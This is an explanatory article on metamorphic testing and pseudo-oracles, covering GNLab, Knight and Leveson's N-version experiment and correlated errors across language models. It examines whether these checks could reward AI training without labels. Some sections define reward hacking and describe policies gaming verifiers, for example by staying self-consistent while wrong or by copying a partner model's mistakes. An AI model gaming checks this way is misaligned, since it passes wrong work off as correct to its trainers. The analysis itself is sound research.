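# Metamorphic relations as reward signals when correct outputs are unknown

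## Testing a program when nobody knows the right answer

Metamorphic testing checks software by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for any of them. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998), a short technical report, introduced the method with four small examples, including a shortest-path program and a solver for linear equations. Testers have since used it on compilers, search engines, machine-learning classifiers and biological simulators. People who train AI models have recently taken an interest in it too. They reward outputs that pass an automatic check, usually by comparing them with a stored correct answer. Many tasks have no stored answer, and for those they might instead check whether the outputs satisfy a metamorphic relation.

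### The oracle problem

In an ordinary test, the tester runs the program on an input and compares the result with the correct output. A test oracle is any means of checking whether a program's output on a given input is correct, such as a table of expected values, an expert, or a slow but trusted calculation. The oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or using one is impractical. Elaine Weyuker described both cases in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. In the second, she wrote, it is "theoretically possible, but practically too difficult to determine the correct output".

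*An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) tests GNLab, an open-source simulator of gene regulatory networks. GNLab takes a graph in which each node is a gene and each edge has a weight between −1 and 1 for the influence of one gene on another, positive for activation and negative for repression. It outputs the expression of every gene as the simulation runs. One of the test networks came from yeast and had 477 nodes and 906 edges. No table lists the right output for it, and working it out by hand would mean doing the whole simulation again. Measurements on real yeast would not show whether the code is correct, since a mismatch could come from the biological model as easily as from the code. A tester can compare the output with that of a second, independently written simulator (a pseudo-oracle), but when the two disagree,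 nobody knows which one is right. A tester can also use tiny networks whose behaviour is obvious, but these cover very little of what the program has to handle.

Chen and colleagues tested GNLab without knowing the correct expression level of any gene, but they knew how some of its outputs should relate. An edge of weight zero means no influence, so adding one to any network should leave every output unchanged. They tried this on random networks, on the yeast network and on a larger one from *E. coli*, and the output changed each time. The cause was a formula that turned an edge's weight $w$ into a parameter $K = 2000 - 1950|w|$, where a smaller $K$ means a stronger influence. $K$ is 50 at full weight and rises to 2000 at zero weight, which is large but finite, so a gene that should have had no effect kept a weak one. GNLab satisfied the other nine relations they tried.

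### Relations and the five steps

A metamorphic relation is a property that must hold between the outputs of a correct program on two or more related inputs. Let $f$ be the function that the program is supposed to compute. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review of the field's first twenty years, define a relation as a necessary property of $f$ over a sequence of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $n \geq 2$, and their outputs $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$. Most relations in use have a simpler shape, an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

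$$R_{\text{in}}(x_1, x_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_{\text{out}}(f(x_1), f(x_2))$$

Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, illustrate metamorphic testing with the sine function. Few people could say offhand whether −0.5365 is a correct value for sin(12). But $\sin x = \sin(\pi - x)$ for every $x$, so the tester can run the program on 12 and on $\pi - 12$ and check whether the results match, up to rounding. Here 12 is the source input and $\pi - 12$ is the follow-up input.

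The output relation need not be equality. For example, a search engine should report at least as many results for one keyword as for that keyword plus a second one. Invariance relations require the output to stay the same, while change relations require it to change in a stated way. The linear-equation solver in the 1998 report has one of each. Swapping two rows of the matrix, along with the matching entries on the right-hand side, must leave the solution unchanged. Swapping two columns must swap the values of the two corresponding unknowns. A property of a single output, such as a sine never exceeding 1, is also a good check, but it is not a metamorphic relation because it involves only one input.

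In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) break the procedure into five steps and illustrate it with a program $P$ that finds the shortest path between two nodes of an undirected graph $G$. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so on a large graph nobody can list them all to check that the program's path is the shortest.

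1. The tester identifies a necessary property of the program, usually from its specification, and writes it as a relation. Every edge of an undirected graph runs both ways, so swapping start and goal must leave the length of the shortest path unchanged.
2. The tester picks source inputs by any ordinary method, for instance at random. Say this gives $(G, a, b)$.
3. From each source input the tester builds the follow-up input that the relation calls for, here $(G, b, a)$.
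4. The program runs on both.
5. The tester checks whether $|P(G, a, b)| = |P(G, b, a)|$, where the bars stand for the length of a path.

Only the first step takes thought. A script can do the rest, on as many graphs as the tester cares to generate.

The 1998 report includes a faulty shortest-path program on which to try this. A correct program of this type stores the shortest distance found so far to each node and replaces it only when it finds a shorter one. The faulty program replaces it with every new distance it finds, even a longer one. Suppose a triangle has an edge of length 1 from $a$ to $b$, one of length 3 from $a$ to $c$, and one of length 5 from $b$ to $c$. Going from $a$ to $c$, the program first records the direct distance, 3. It then visits $b$, finds the detour of length 1 + 5, and overwrites the 3 with a 6. Going from $c$ to $a$, it reaches $a$ before it considers the detour,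 and returns 3. The two lengths differ, so the program has a fault.

### What a violation proves

A program that computes $f$ satisfies every relation that $f$ satisfies, so a program that violates one of them does not compute $f$. But a program can satisfy a relation and still be wrong, as the same faulty program shows. If the triangle is changed so that $a$ to $b$ is 2, $b$ to $c$ is 3 and $a$ to $c$ is 4, the program visits $b$ first in both directions, overwrites the correct 4 with 5 each time, and satisfies the relation with two wrong answers.

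A second relation from the 1998 report does catch the error on this triangle. If a shortest path from $a$ to $c$ passes through $b$, then the shortest distances from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$ must add up to the shortest distance from $a$ to $c$. The program returned a path through $b$ with length 5, but for the two parts separately it returns 2 and 6, which add up to 8. This relation does not quite fit the implication above, because the tester cannot build the follow-up inputs without first seeing which path the program returned. Adding relations therefore helps, but Chen and colleagues point out in their review that even a complete set of relations might fall short of an oracle, since each is a necessary property and together they need not be sufficient. A tester also tries only some inputs, and a relation that holds on all of them may still fail on another.

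So a violation is proof and a satisfied relation is, at best, encouragement. Even the proof has conditions attached.

The relation has to be valid for the task. On a map with one-way streets, the way back may be longer than the way there, in which case the swap test would reject a correct program. Segura and colleagues note that a relation may have preconditions that restrict which source inputs it applies to. Somebody has to judge whether the relation is valid, and that judgement can be delicate. GNLab computed exactly what its formula specified, and its behaviour counts as a fault only because people who simulate gene networks agree that an edge of weight zero should have no effect.

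The output also has to be deterministic, or the relation has to allow for chance. A simulator that draws random numbers can give different outputs for the same input even if it has no bugs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that identical prompts may also produce different responses from a language model, even when it always picks its most probable next word, because of differences in implementation and hardware. If two related questions each have a single right answer and a model answers them inconsistently, at least one answer is wrong, but the change in wording may not have caused the inconsistency. Where many answers are acceptable, a difference may not indicate an error.

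### Policies, rewards and verifiers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it produce outputs and giving each one a score, called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. After each batch of responses, training adjusts the model to make responses with a high reward more probable. A program called the verifier computes the reward, which in the simplest case is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. With these rewards, training increases the probability that the verifier accepts the model's response.

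Reinforcement learning works very well when a model's answers can be checked against known correct ones. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by comparing its final answers with the correct ones, without constraining its reasoning. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

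Reward hacking is scoring high on the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define this formally in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts a response and $c(x,y)$ be 1 if the response is correct. A hack is a response with $R = 1$ and $c = 0$, for example code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they leave out. The average reward is the share of correct responses plus the share of hacks, and the training procedure cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a policy starts with 50% correct responses and 10% hacks, and ends with 30% correct responses and 50% hacks. Its average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8 even though it gives fewer correct responses.

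Moya and colleagues assume that their verifier never rejects a correct response ($c \leq R$). A valid relation on a deterministic program satisfies this assumption because every correct program passes. Some wrong programs also pass, such as the shortest-path program on the second triangle.

A label is a known correct output for a particular input, and the usual verifiers depend on labels. A mathematics verifier compares the final answer with a stored one. A coding verifier runs the program on test inputs and compares the results with expected outputs that somebody had to supply. Without labels, this kind of training is impossible unless there is another source of reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero remained weak at writing and at open-domain questions. The *DeepSeek-R1* preprint (2025) explains that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal,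 the developers relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

The common substitute is a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which responses people prefer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared reward models with verifiers and found that progress on open-ended tasks needs a reward model, while progress with a verifier levels off regardless of which prompts the developers train on. This result counts against the verifiers in the comparison, but it leaves open how well a verifier that needs no labels could work.

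### Checking what the policy made, or what it answers

A trainer could apply a relation in two places. One is the artefact the policy produces, which the verifier runs on several inputs to test the relation. If the policy has written a shortest-path program, for example, the verifier runs it from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $a$ and compares the lengths. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with logical rules, running each rule a second time after renaming the objects in the task.

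The trainer could also skip the program and check the policy's own answers by asking for the distance from $a$ to $b$ and then, in a fresh prompt, for the distance from $b$ to $a$. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that labels the sentiment of a sentence, where the label should stay the same when "The movie is good" becomes "The movie is excellent". *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* uses two kinds of edit on problems that involve quantities: adding a redundant clause, which must leave the answer unchanged, and reversing a comparison or scaling a quantity, which must normally change it. The second kind matters because a model that ignores the altered condition and repeats a memorised result would always pass the first check.

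The same logic applies to checking a program the policy wrote and checking the policy's own answers, but checks on the program give better evidence. The program is finished before the verifier chooses the follow-up inputs. If it is deterministic, it behaves the same way on every run, and the verifier can try thousands of inputs with little compute. The policy's answers vary from sample to sample, and every extra question requires another generation. A more basic worry is that the policy can learn to pass a check on its answers by agreeing with itself while being wrong, whereas to pass a check on a program it has to write one whose behaviour has the required property.

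Training rewards already make limited use of relations. *NormWorlds-CF* (2026) groups its reward by invariance and change relations, but it still relies on known correct answers. Without those answers, the asymmetry between violating and satisfying a relation becomes a problem. A tester looks for violations, each of which proves that the program has a fault, and the program stays the same until a person understands the fault and repairs it. A trainer would reward the policy for satisfying the relation, which doesn't prove that an output is correct, and the policy would change after every reward. It is unclear whether the relation would still separate right outputs from wrong ones once training pushes every output towards satisfying it.

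## Pseudo-oracles and the errors that independent programs share

Elaine Weyuker described the oracle problem in 1982, but she and Martin Davis had already proposed a remedy in *Pseudo-oracles for Non-testable Programs* (1981). They suggested independently writing a second program, called a pseudo-oracle, to the same specification, running both programs on the same inputs and investigating every disagreement. If each input has exactly one correct output, a disagreement proves that at least one program is wrong. Agreement does not prove that either is right, because both may contain the same error.

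A trainer without labels could apply the same idea by rewarding a model whenever its answer matches a different model's. This reward is less reliable the more often the two models are wrong in the same way. Software engineers have studied such shared errors in programs since the 1980s.

### How often two programs are wrong together

Suppose two programs answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 5% of inputs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of inputs. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always agree, so comparing the programs' outputs misses these cases. But the comparison exposes the other 95% of the first program's errors, because the second program answers those inputs correctly.

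Some real inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10% are hard, and each program errs on 41% of the hard inputs and 1% of the rest, so its overall error rate is 5%. Even if the errors are independent among inputs of the same difficulty, both programs are wrong on 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.69% of inputs. That is nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if errors were independent across all inputs. Disagreements expose only 66% of the first program's errors.

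The programmers in this example never copied from each other. Their programs fail together only because they find the same inputs hard. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee put this in general form in 1985. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. Then for two programs written separately,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

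The first term is the figure for independent errors, here 0.0025, and the second is the variance in difficulty, here 0.0144. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so on almost any real task, separately written programs will fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

For a given pair with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the same probability in terms of the correlation $\rho$ between the errors:

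$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \text{where } \sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of program $i$'s errors, counting an error as 1 and a correct answer as 0. In the example with hard inputs, $\rho$ is about 0.3. If $\rho$ were 1, both programs would be wrong on the same 5% of inputs. Two programs that are each 95% accurate can therefore share anywhere from none to all of their errors, and the tester can't determine how many from their accuracy alone. When a question has many possible answers, two programs can also be wrong in different ways, and then comparing their answers reveals an error.

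### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. Some engineers also wanted to use a pair of versions for testing, much as Davis and Weyuker had suggested, but with less investigation. They would run the pair on a great many inputs and assume the output was correct whenever the two agreed. Both uses rely on separate programmers making different mistakes.

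John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The program checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, and produces 241 true-or-false results. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which earlier researchers had run on several million test cases.

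Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of shared failures expected if versions failed independently. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds.

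Avizienis and several of his former students objected strongly that the programmers were students, that 200 tests were too few, that the program was small, and that Knight and Leveson had not followed a disciplined development process. They also pointed to their own experiment at UCLA, which had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) answers these points one by one. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a version whose failures correlated with those of a version by a student who had none. The UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had meanwhile run 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and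 also rejected independence.

One of the objections is that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever two versions were both wrong, even if their outputs differed. This matters more for a pseudo-oracle than it did for their experiment. Their count is reasonable for a system that has to keep working, since it has no correct output to use without a correct majority. But a tester would notice that the outputs differed, so the 1,255 joint failures are an upper limit on the inputs where a comparison would have missed an error. The true number may be close to that limit, because the outcome was the same when Knight and Leveson repeated the voting on each of the 241 results separately. Two versions that are wrong about the same true-or-false result necessarily agree on it.

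Additional versions were still useful in the experiment. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a majority of three failed on only 0.004%. Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions' failures were not independent for their problem, and that reliability estimates based on independence may be far too optimistic.

### Nine seismic packages

Knight and Leveson had a trusted program to compare against, but scientists often don't. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts studied this situation in software used to search for oil and gas, which puts recorded seismic waves through a long series of mathematical steps. Competing companies had written their own packages, partly from the same published algorithms. Hatton and Roberts gave nine of these packages the same data and settings and compared the results after each step.

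*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports that the packages' results agreed to about six significant figures after reading in the data, but to only one by the end. The geologists who use the results need two or three, and a mistake can put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place. Disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the original study's abstract, which Wilson (2021) reproduces in *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*. Differences between computers explain little of this, since the results of a single package still agreed to four figures when it was moved from one machine to another. Several times the researchers reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, and each time the developers found a fault and eliminated the discrepancy by correcting it.

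The pseudo-oracle worked here as Davis and Weyuker intended, finding real faults in mature commercial software without anyone needing to know the correct output. The study provides much less evidence about shared errors. The disagreements were not random, since the results fell into clusters and the outlier was a different package at different steps. Wilson takes this to mean that the developers made similar mistakes. That may be right, but without the correct output, Hatton and Roberts could not count the errors that all nine packages shared.

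Disagreement also becomes harder to interpret when the specification is loose. The packages differed two to seven times as much on steps where each company used its own variant of a method as on the published algorithms. Wilson describes a more extreme case from social science, in which 29 analyses of one dataset tested the same two hypotheses and some found significant effects in opposite directions. Much of the disagreement came from defensible choices about what to measure.

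### Programs and answers from language models

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models, and asked each for a version in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed, but two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Within a single language the excess was much larger, from 17 times the expected number in Python to 155 times in Pascal. Versions from different tools also often shared failures. Among the 158 such pairs in which both versions had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

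Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous when the points lie almost in a line, even though a much smaller circle would contain them. Majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible triples never failed. Voting removed mistakes that only one version had made, but it could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three had made it.

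A metamorphic relation would have exposed this fault without a second program. Moving one of the three points into the triangle they form cannot enlarge the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit in a circle of radius 1. If the last point moves down to (0, 0.1), the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. For a radius of 2, a faulty version reports that the original points fit and the new ones do not, which is impossible. A tester with the same misconception as the models might never think of this relation.

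Both experiments used the same small, geometry-heavy problem, so the exact excess may not carry over to other programs. Studies of question answering are much broader. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two wrong models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

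In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. They calculate how often two models agree, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, $c_{\text{exp}}$. Similarity is then

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

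which is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. The more capable the models, the more alike their mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so uneven difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Ron and colleagues note that their models shared training data, which is a plausible cause here too, though neither study establishes it.

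More recent work shows the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, which required them to produce an answer instead of choosing one. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs would predict. The 5.2% probably overstates how often agreement misleads, because the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer and a mistake in the answer key would look just like a universal failure.

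One precaution is to pick models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true, using small classifiers (probes) to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.26 across families and 0.36 within a family. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% against 9.8%, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher. This is because, in the formula above, shared errors also depend on $p_1 p_2$, which a change of family reduces only if the new partner is more accurate.

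### Agreement as a reward

Suppose a trainer replaces the answer key with a partner model and rewards the policy whenever the two answers match. This verifier accepts a wrong answer if the partner gives the same one, and rejects a correct answer if the partner is wrong. A valid metamorphic relation on a deterministic program can accept wrong outputs but never rejects correct ones.

Kim and colleagues saw both kinds of error when they used one model's answers to mark the others. Each marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it shared some of their mistakes. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions that it got wrong itself. A policy that starts out better than its partner would therefore lose reward for correct answers to questions that the partner gets wrong.

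Davis and Weyuker's tester and the developers of the seismic packages investigated a disagreement before changing anything. The reward penalizes the policy for every disagreement without this investigation, even when the partner model is wrong. The policy therefore gets the highest reward by predicting the partner's answer.

Suppose one of the two programs with 5% error rates is the policy and the other is its partner. With errors clustered on hard inputs, they agree at first on 93.4% of questions, and their disagreements expose 66% of the policy's errors. If training succeeds completely, they agree on every question, and the average reward rises from 0.934 to 1, but the policy is still right 95% of the time. It now makes exactly the same errors as its partner, so comparing the two no longer exposes any of them. A policy that started at 97% accuracy would have dropped to 95%.

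Training rarely goes that far, and before it does the policy may learn something useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already practised the task. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, 4.1 percentage points below their teachers. They gained 7.4 points and overtook the teachers, so they cannot have copied every mistake. They gained most on tasks where they had initially differed most from their teachers (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy). But this was ordinary training on a fixed set of answers, and reinforcement learning can keep rewarding agreement long after the useful differences are gone. Majority votes among samples from one model start with fewer of these differences.

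The trainer would have trouble noticing when agreement stops being informative, because the agreement rate rises whether the policy is learning the task or its partner's mistakes, and measuring the correlation between errors normally takes labels. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial solution that amounts to a metamorphic relation. They ask two models about a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both statements, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which statement is false. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then proves a shared error rate of at least 6%, when the real rate is 10%.

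In the remaining 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which is consistent and so looks the same as a correct answer. Once models have learned to give consistent answers to such pairs, they make nearly all of their errors this way, and the check finds almost none of them, however many errors the two models share.

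## How many faults metamorphic relations catch, and how many false alarms they raise

A metamorphic relation misses a fault when a faulty program satisfies it, and raises a false alarm when a correct program appears to violate it. Researchers usually measure missed faults with mutation testing. They take a program they believe to be correct, make hundreds of copies with one small error in each, and count the copies that violate a relation. A typical copy, or mutant, has a plus sign in place of a minus, or "less than" in place of "less than or equal to".

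### Ninety-nine relations for five programs

Liu and colleagues used mutants to test how close a set of relations can come to a true oracle. They chose five Java programs that solve textbook problems and used a tool to generate between 212 and 1,905 mutants of each. Computing students at four universities, none with practical experience of testing, proposed the relations. Each student had three hours of training, half tutorial and half exercise with feedback, and then worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program. The trainers checked every proposal, usually in less than a minute, and discarded 11 as invalid, a tenth of the total. They kept 99 distinct relations.

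Even without an oracle or any relations, a tester can run a program on random inputs and notice when it crashes. A tester with an oracle also notices wrong outputs. In this experiment the unmodified program served as the oracle for its own mutants. Let $n_{\text{crash}}$ be the number of mutants that crash, $n_{\text{oracle}}$ the number that crash or give an output the oracle rejects, and $n_{\text{MR}}$ the number that crash or violate a relation. Liu and colleagues then calculate

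$$\text{score} = \frac{n_{\text{MR}} - n_{\text{crash}}}{n_{\text{oracle}} - n_{\text{crash}}}.$$

The score is 0 if the relations expose no more mutants than crashes do, and 1 if they expose as many as the oracle. For example, if 100 mutants crash and the oracle exposes 200, relations that expose 180 score 0.8. Each approach could run each mutant about 1,000 times.

| Task of the program | Lines of code | Mutants | Relations | Score of all relations together | Average number of relations needed for a score of 0.9 |
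|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the nearest neighbours of a point | 153 | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Minimizing a finite automaton | 929 | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Packing several knapsacks | 808 | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 259 | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Covering a set with few subsets | 211 | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Three scores exceed 1 because the oracle and the relations were given different inputs. The oracle judged outputs on 1,000 random inputs. With 22 relations that each need one follow-up, the same limit allows only 43 random inputs and the 946 follow-ups built from them. Some mutants produce wrong outputs only on inputs that a random generator rarely produces but a relation's transformation creates. An oracle that also judged the follow-ups would catch every mutant that the relations catch, since a valid relation can fail only if one of the outputs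 is wrong. The score of 1.18 therefore reflects well-chosen inputs and doesn't show that relations judge outputs better than an oracle.

Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1. Each student wrote several, so one student's combined relations for a program did better than single relations, reaching 0.9 in 30 of 51 cases. Pooling the relations from all the students at one university (four to seven people) always gave a score of at least 0.95.

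The weakest sets of relations tended to test the same property repeatedly. Liu and colleagues therefore asked four experienced testers to group the relations by similarity, and compared relations drawn from different groups with the same number drawn at random. Across all programs and testers, the diverse sets exposed more mutants on average, and their results varied less. The improvement in the average was not statistically significant for two of the five programs, and the paper reports significance tests but not the size of the gain.

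The relations also exposed three faults that nobody had inserted, two in the published knapsack program and one in the published matrix program. Liu and colleagues had to correct them before they could make mutants. One line of the knapsack program summed the items' weights instead of their profits, and 11 of the 27 relations caught it. This fault shows why diverse relations help. A relation that only reorders the items could easily miss it, because the program makes the same mistake in any order, while one that changes only the profits has a much better chance of catching it.

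### What an inserted fault stands for

All three real faults look like mutants, since each is a wrong variable or a wrong array index. Using mutants as stand-ins for real faults also has broader support. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) cites a study by Just and colleagues, which found that the detection of mutants is related to the detection of real faults, though the correspondence has limits.

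Liu and colleagues explain their high scores with an old assumption in the field, that programmers are competent and their faulty programs therefore resemble correct ones. In their illustration, the correct program computes a polynomial $f$ and the faulty one a different polynomial $g$, both of degree at most $n$. Then $f - g$ has at most $n$ roots, so the two programs agree on at most $n$ inputs, and a few random checks will almost certainly find a difference. This argument works for checks against known values of $f$, but it applies only loosely to relations, because many functions can satisfy the same relation. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ and $g(x) = x^2 + 1$ differ on every input, yet both give the same output for $x$ and $-x$.

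The assumption of competence is also questionable for a policy in training. A model may misread the task and write a flawless program for a different one. The coding tools in Ron and colleagues' experiment did something similar when they computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle around them. Changing a single operator would not turn one calculation into the other.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, tried to insert faults closer to this kind. From 12 very small scientific programs they made 292 mutants that break something a specialist would care about, such as by eroding a conservation law or switching to a different class of algorithm. About 5% of these overlapped with the 1,250 mutants that an ordinary tool made from the same programs, and three of the five families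 of faults were missing from the ordinary set.

Relations did much worse on these faults. Those designed for the same kind of property as the fault had an average detection score of 0.275, where 1 means that they expose every mutant that really behaves differently from the original program. Other relations averaged 0.061. Even these low scores may be too high, since Li and colleagues suspect that many of the detections had nothing to do with the property that the mutant was meant to break. The difference between matched and other relations was also smaller than the large effect that Li and colleagues had set as their threshold before the experiment. The results cover only 12 tiny programs, but they suggest that a near-perfect score on ordinary mutants is little evidence that relations will catch conceptual mistakes.

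### Lower detection rates on larger software

A genetic algorithm searches for a good solution by repeatedly selecting and recombining the best candidates. *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018) describes relations that exposed 147 of 182 mutants (81%) of such a program. One relation also exposed a real fault that made the program prefer candidates with high values when it should have preferred those with low ones.

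Much of that success depended on testing the parts of the program separately. Relations on the program as a whole exposed only 114 mutants, or 63%. The difference was largest for one of the functions that the algorithm had to minimize. Relations on the function itself exposed all 18 of its mutants, while those on the whole program exposed 7. A verifier that checks only a program's final output is limited to the weaker whole-program relations, unless the task requires the policy to write functions that the verifier can call separately.

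Studies of machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign new cases to classes, have reported both high and very low rates. Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010) tested classifiers with relations that included two about the training data. Reordering the features must not change any prediction, and duplicating all the training examples of one class must not remove any case previously assigned to that class. Their relations exposed 19 of 24 mutants, or 79%. They also found that cross-validation, which measures accuracy on examples held back from training, is not enough to establish that the code is correct. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to two image classifiers. Its relations exposed 71% of the mutants, according to the survey *Machine Learning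 Testing* (2019), but there were only 22 mutants.

Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, applied the relations of Xie and colleagues to 709 mutants of the nearest-neighbour classifier in Weka, a widely used machine-learning package. This classifier gives a new case the most common class among the $k$ training examples closest to it. The relations exposed 105 mutants, or 14.8%. Saha and Kanewala suspect that the 24 mutants in the earlier test came from too narrow a range of error types to represent the faults such a program could have.

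The relations scored far higher, 0.96, on one of Liu and colleagues' five programs, which also finds nearest neighbours. Part of the gap comes from what the two studies count. Liu and colleagues measured the relations against an oracle that ran on a fixed number of inputs, so a mutant that the oracle also missed did not lower the score. Saha and Kanewala counted every mutant whose altered line ran during the tests, even if its output never changed. Saha and Kanewala's program also returns only one of five class labels, so an error in the distances often makes no difference to the output. An oracle with the same test inputs might have missed many of the remaining 604 mutants too, but Saha and Kanewala did not run one. Without that comparison, 14.8% is a poor estimate of how far the relations fall short of an answer key, though it is a fair estimate of the share of faults they expose in practice.

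Some relations cannot expose certain faults, however many inputs a tester tries. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, inserted ten faults into a neural network that predicts how a fluid flows around a cylinder. The network represents the fluid as a mesh of numbered points, and renumbering the points should reorder the predictions without changing their values. This relation exposed none of the ten faults, because none of them made the predictions depend on the numbering. A mirror-image relation responded to faults in the physical quantities and in the connections between points. A check that fluid neither appears nor disappears responded to faults at the boundaries and in the scaling of the data.

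### Checking that a relation is valid for the case at hand

The same study sets out when a violation should count. Li and colleagues accept a relation only if it meets four conditions:

1. It has a basis in the physics or in the software.
2. The input satisfies the preconditions of the transformation.
3. The boundary conditions still make sense after the transformation, and the tester knows how to map the new output back to the old one.
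4. The tolerance for differences is larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself.

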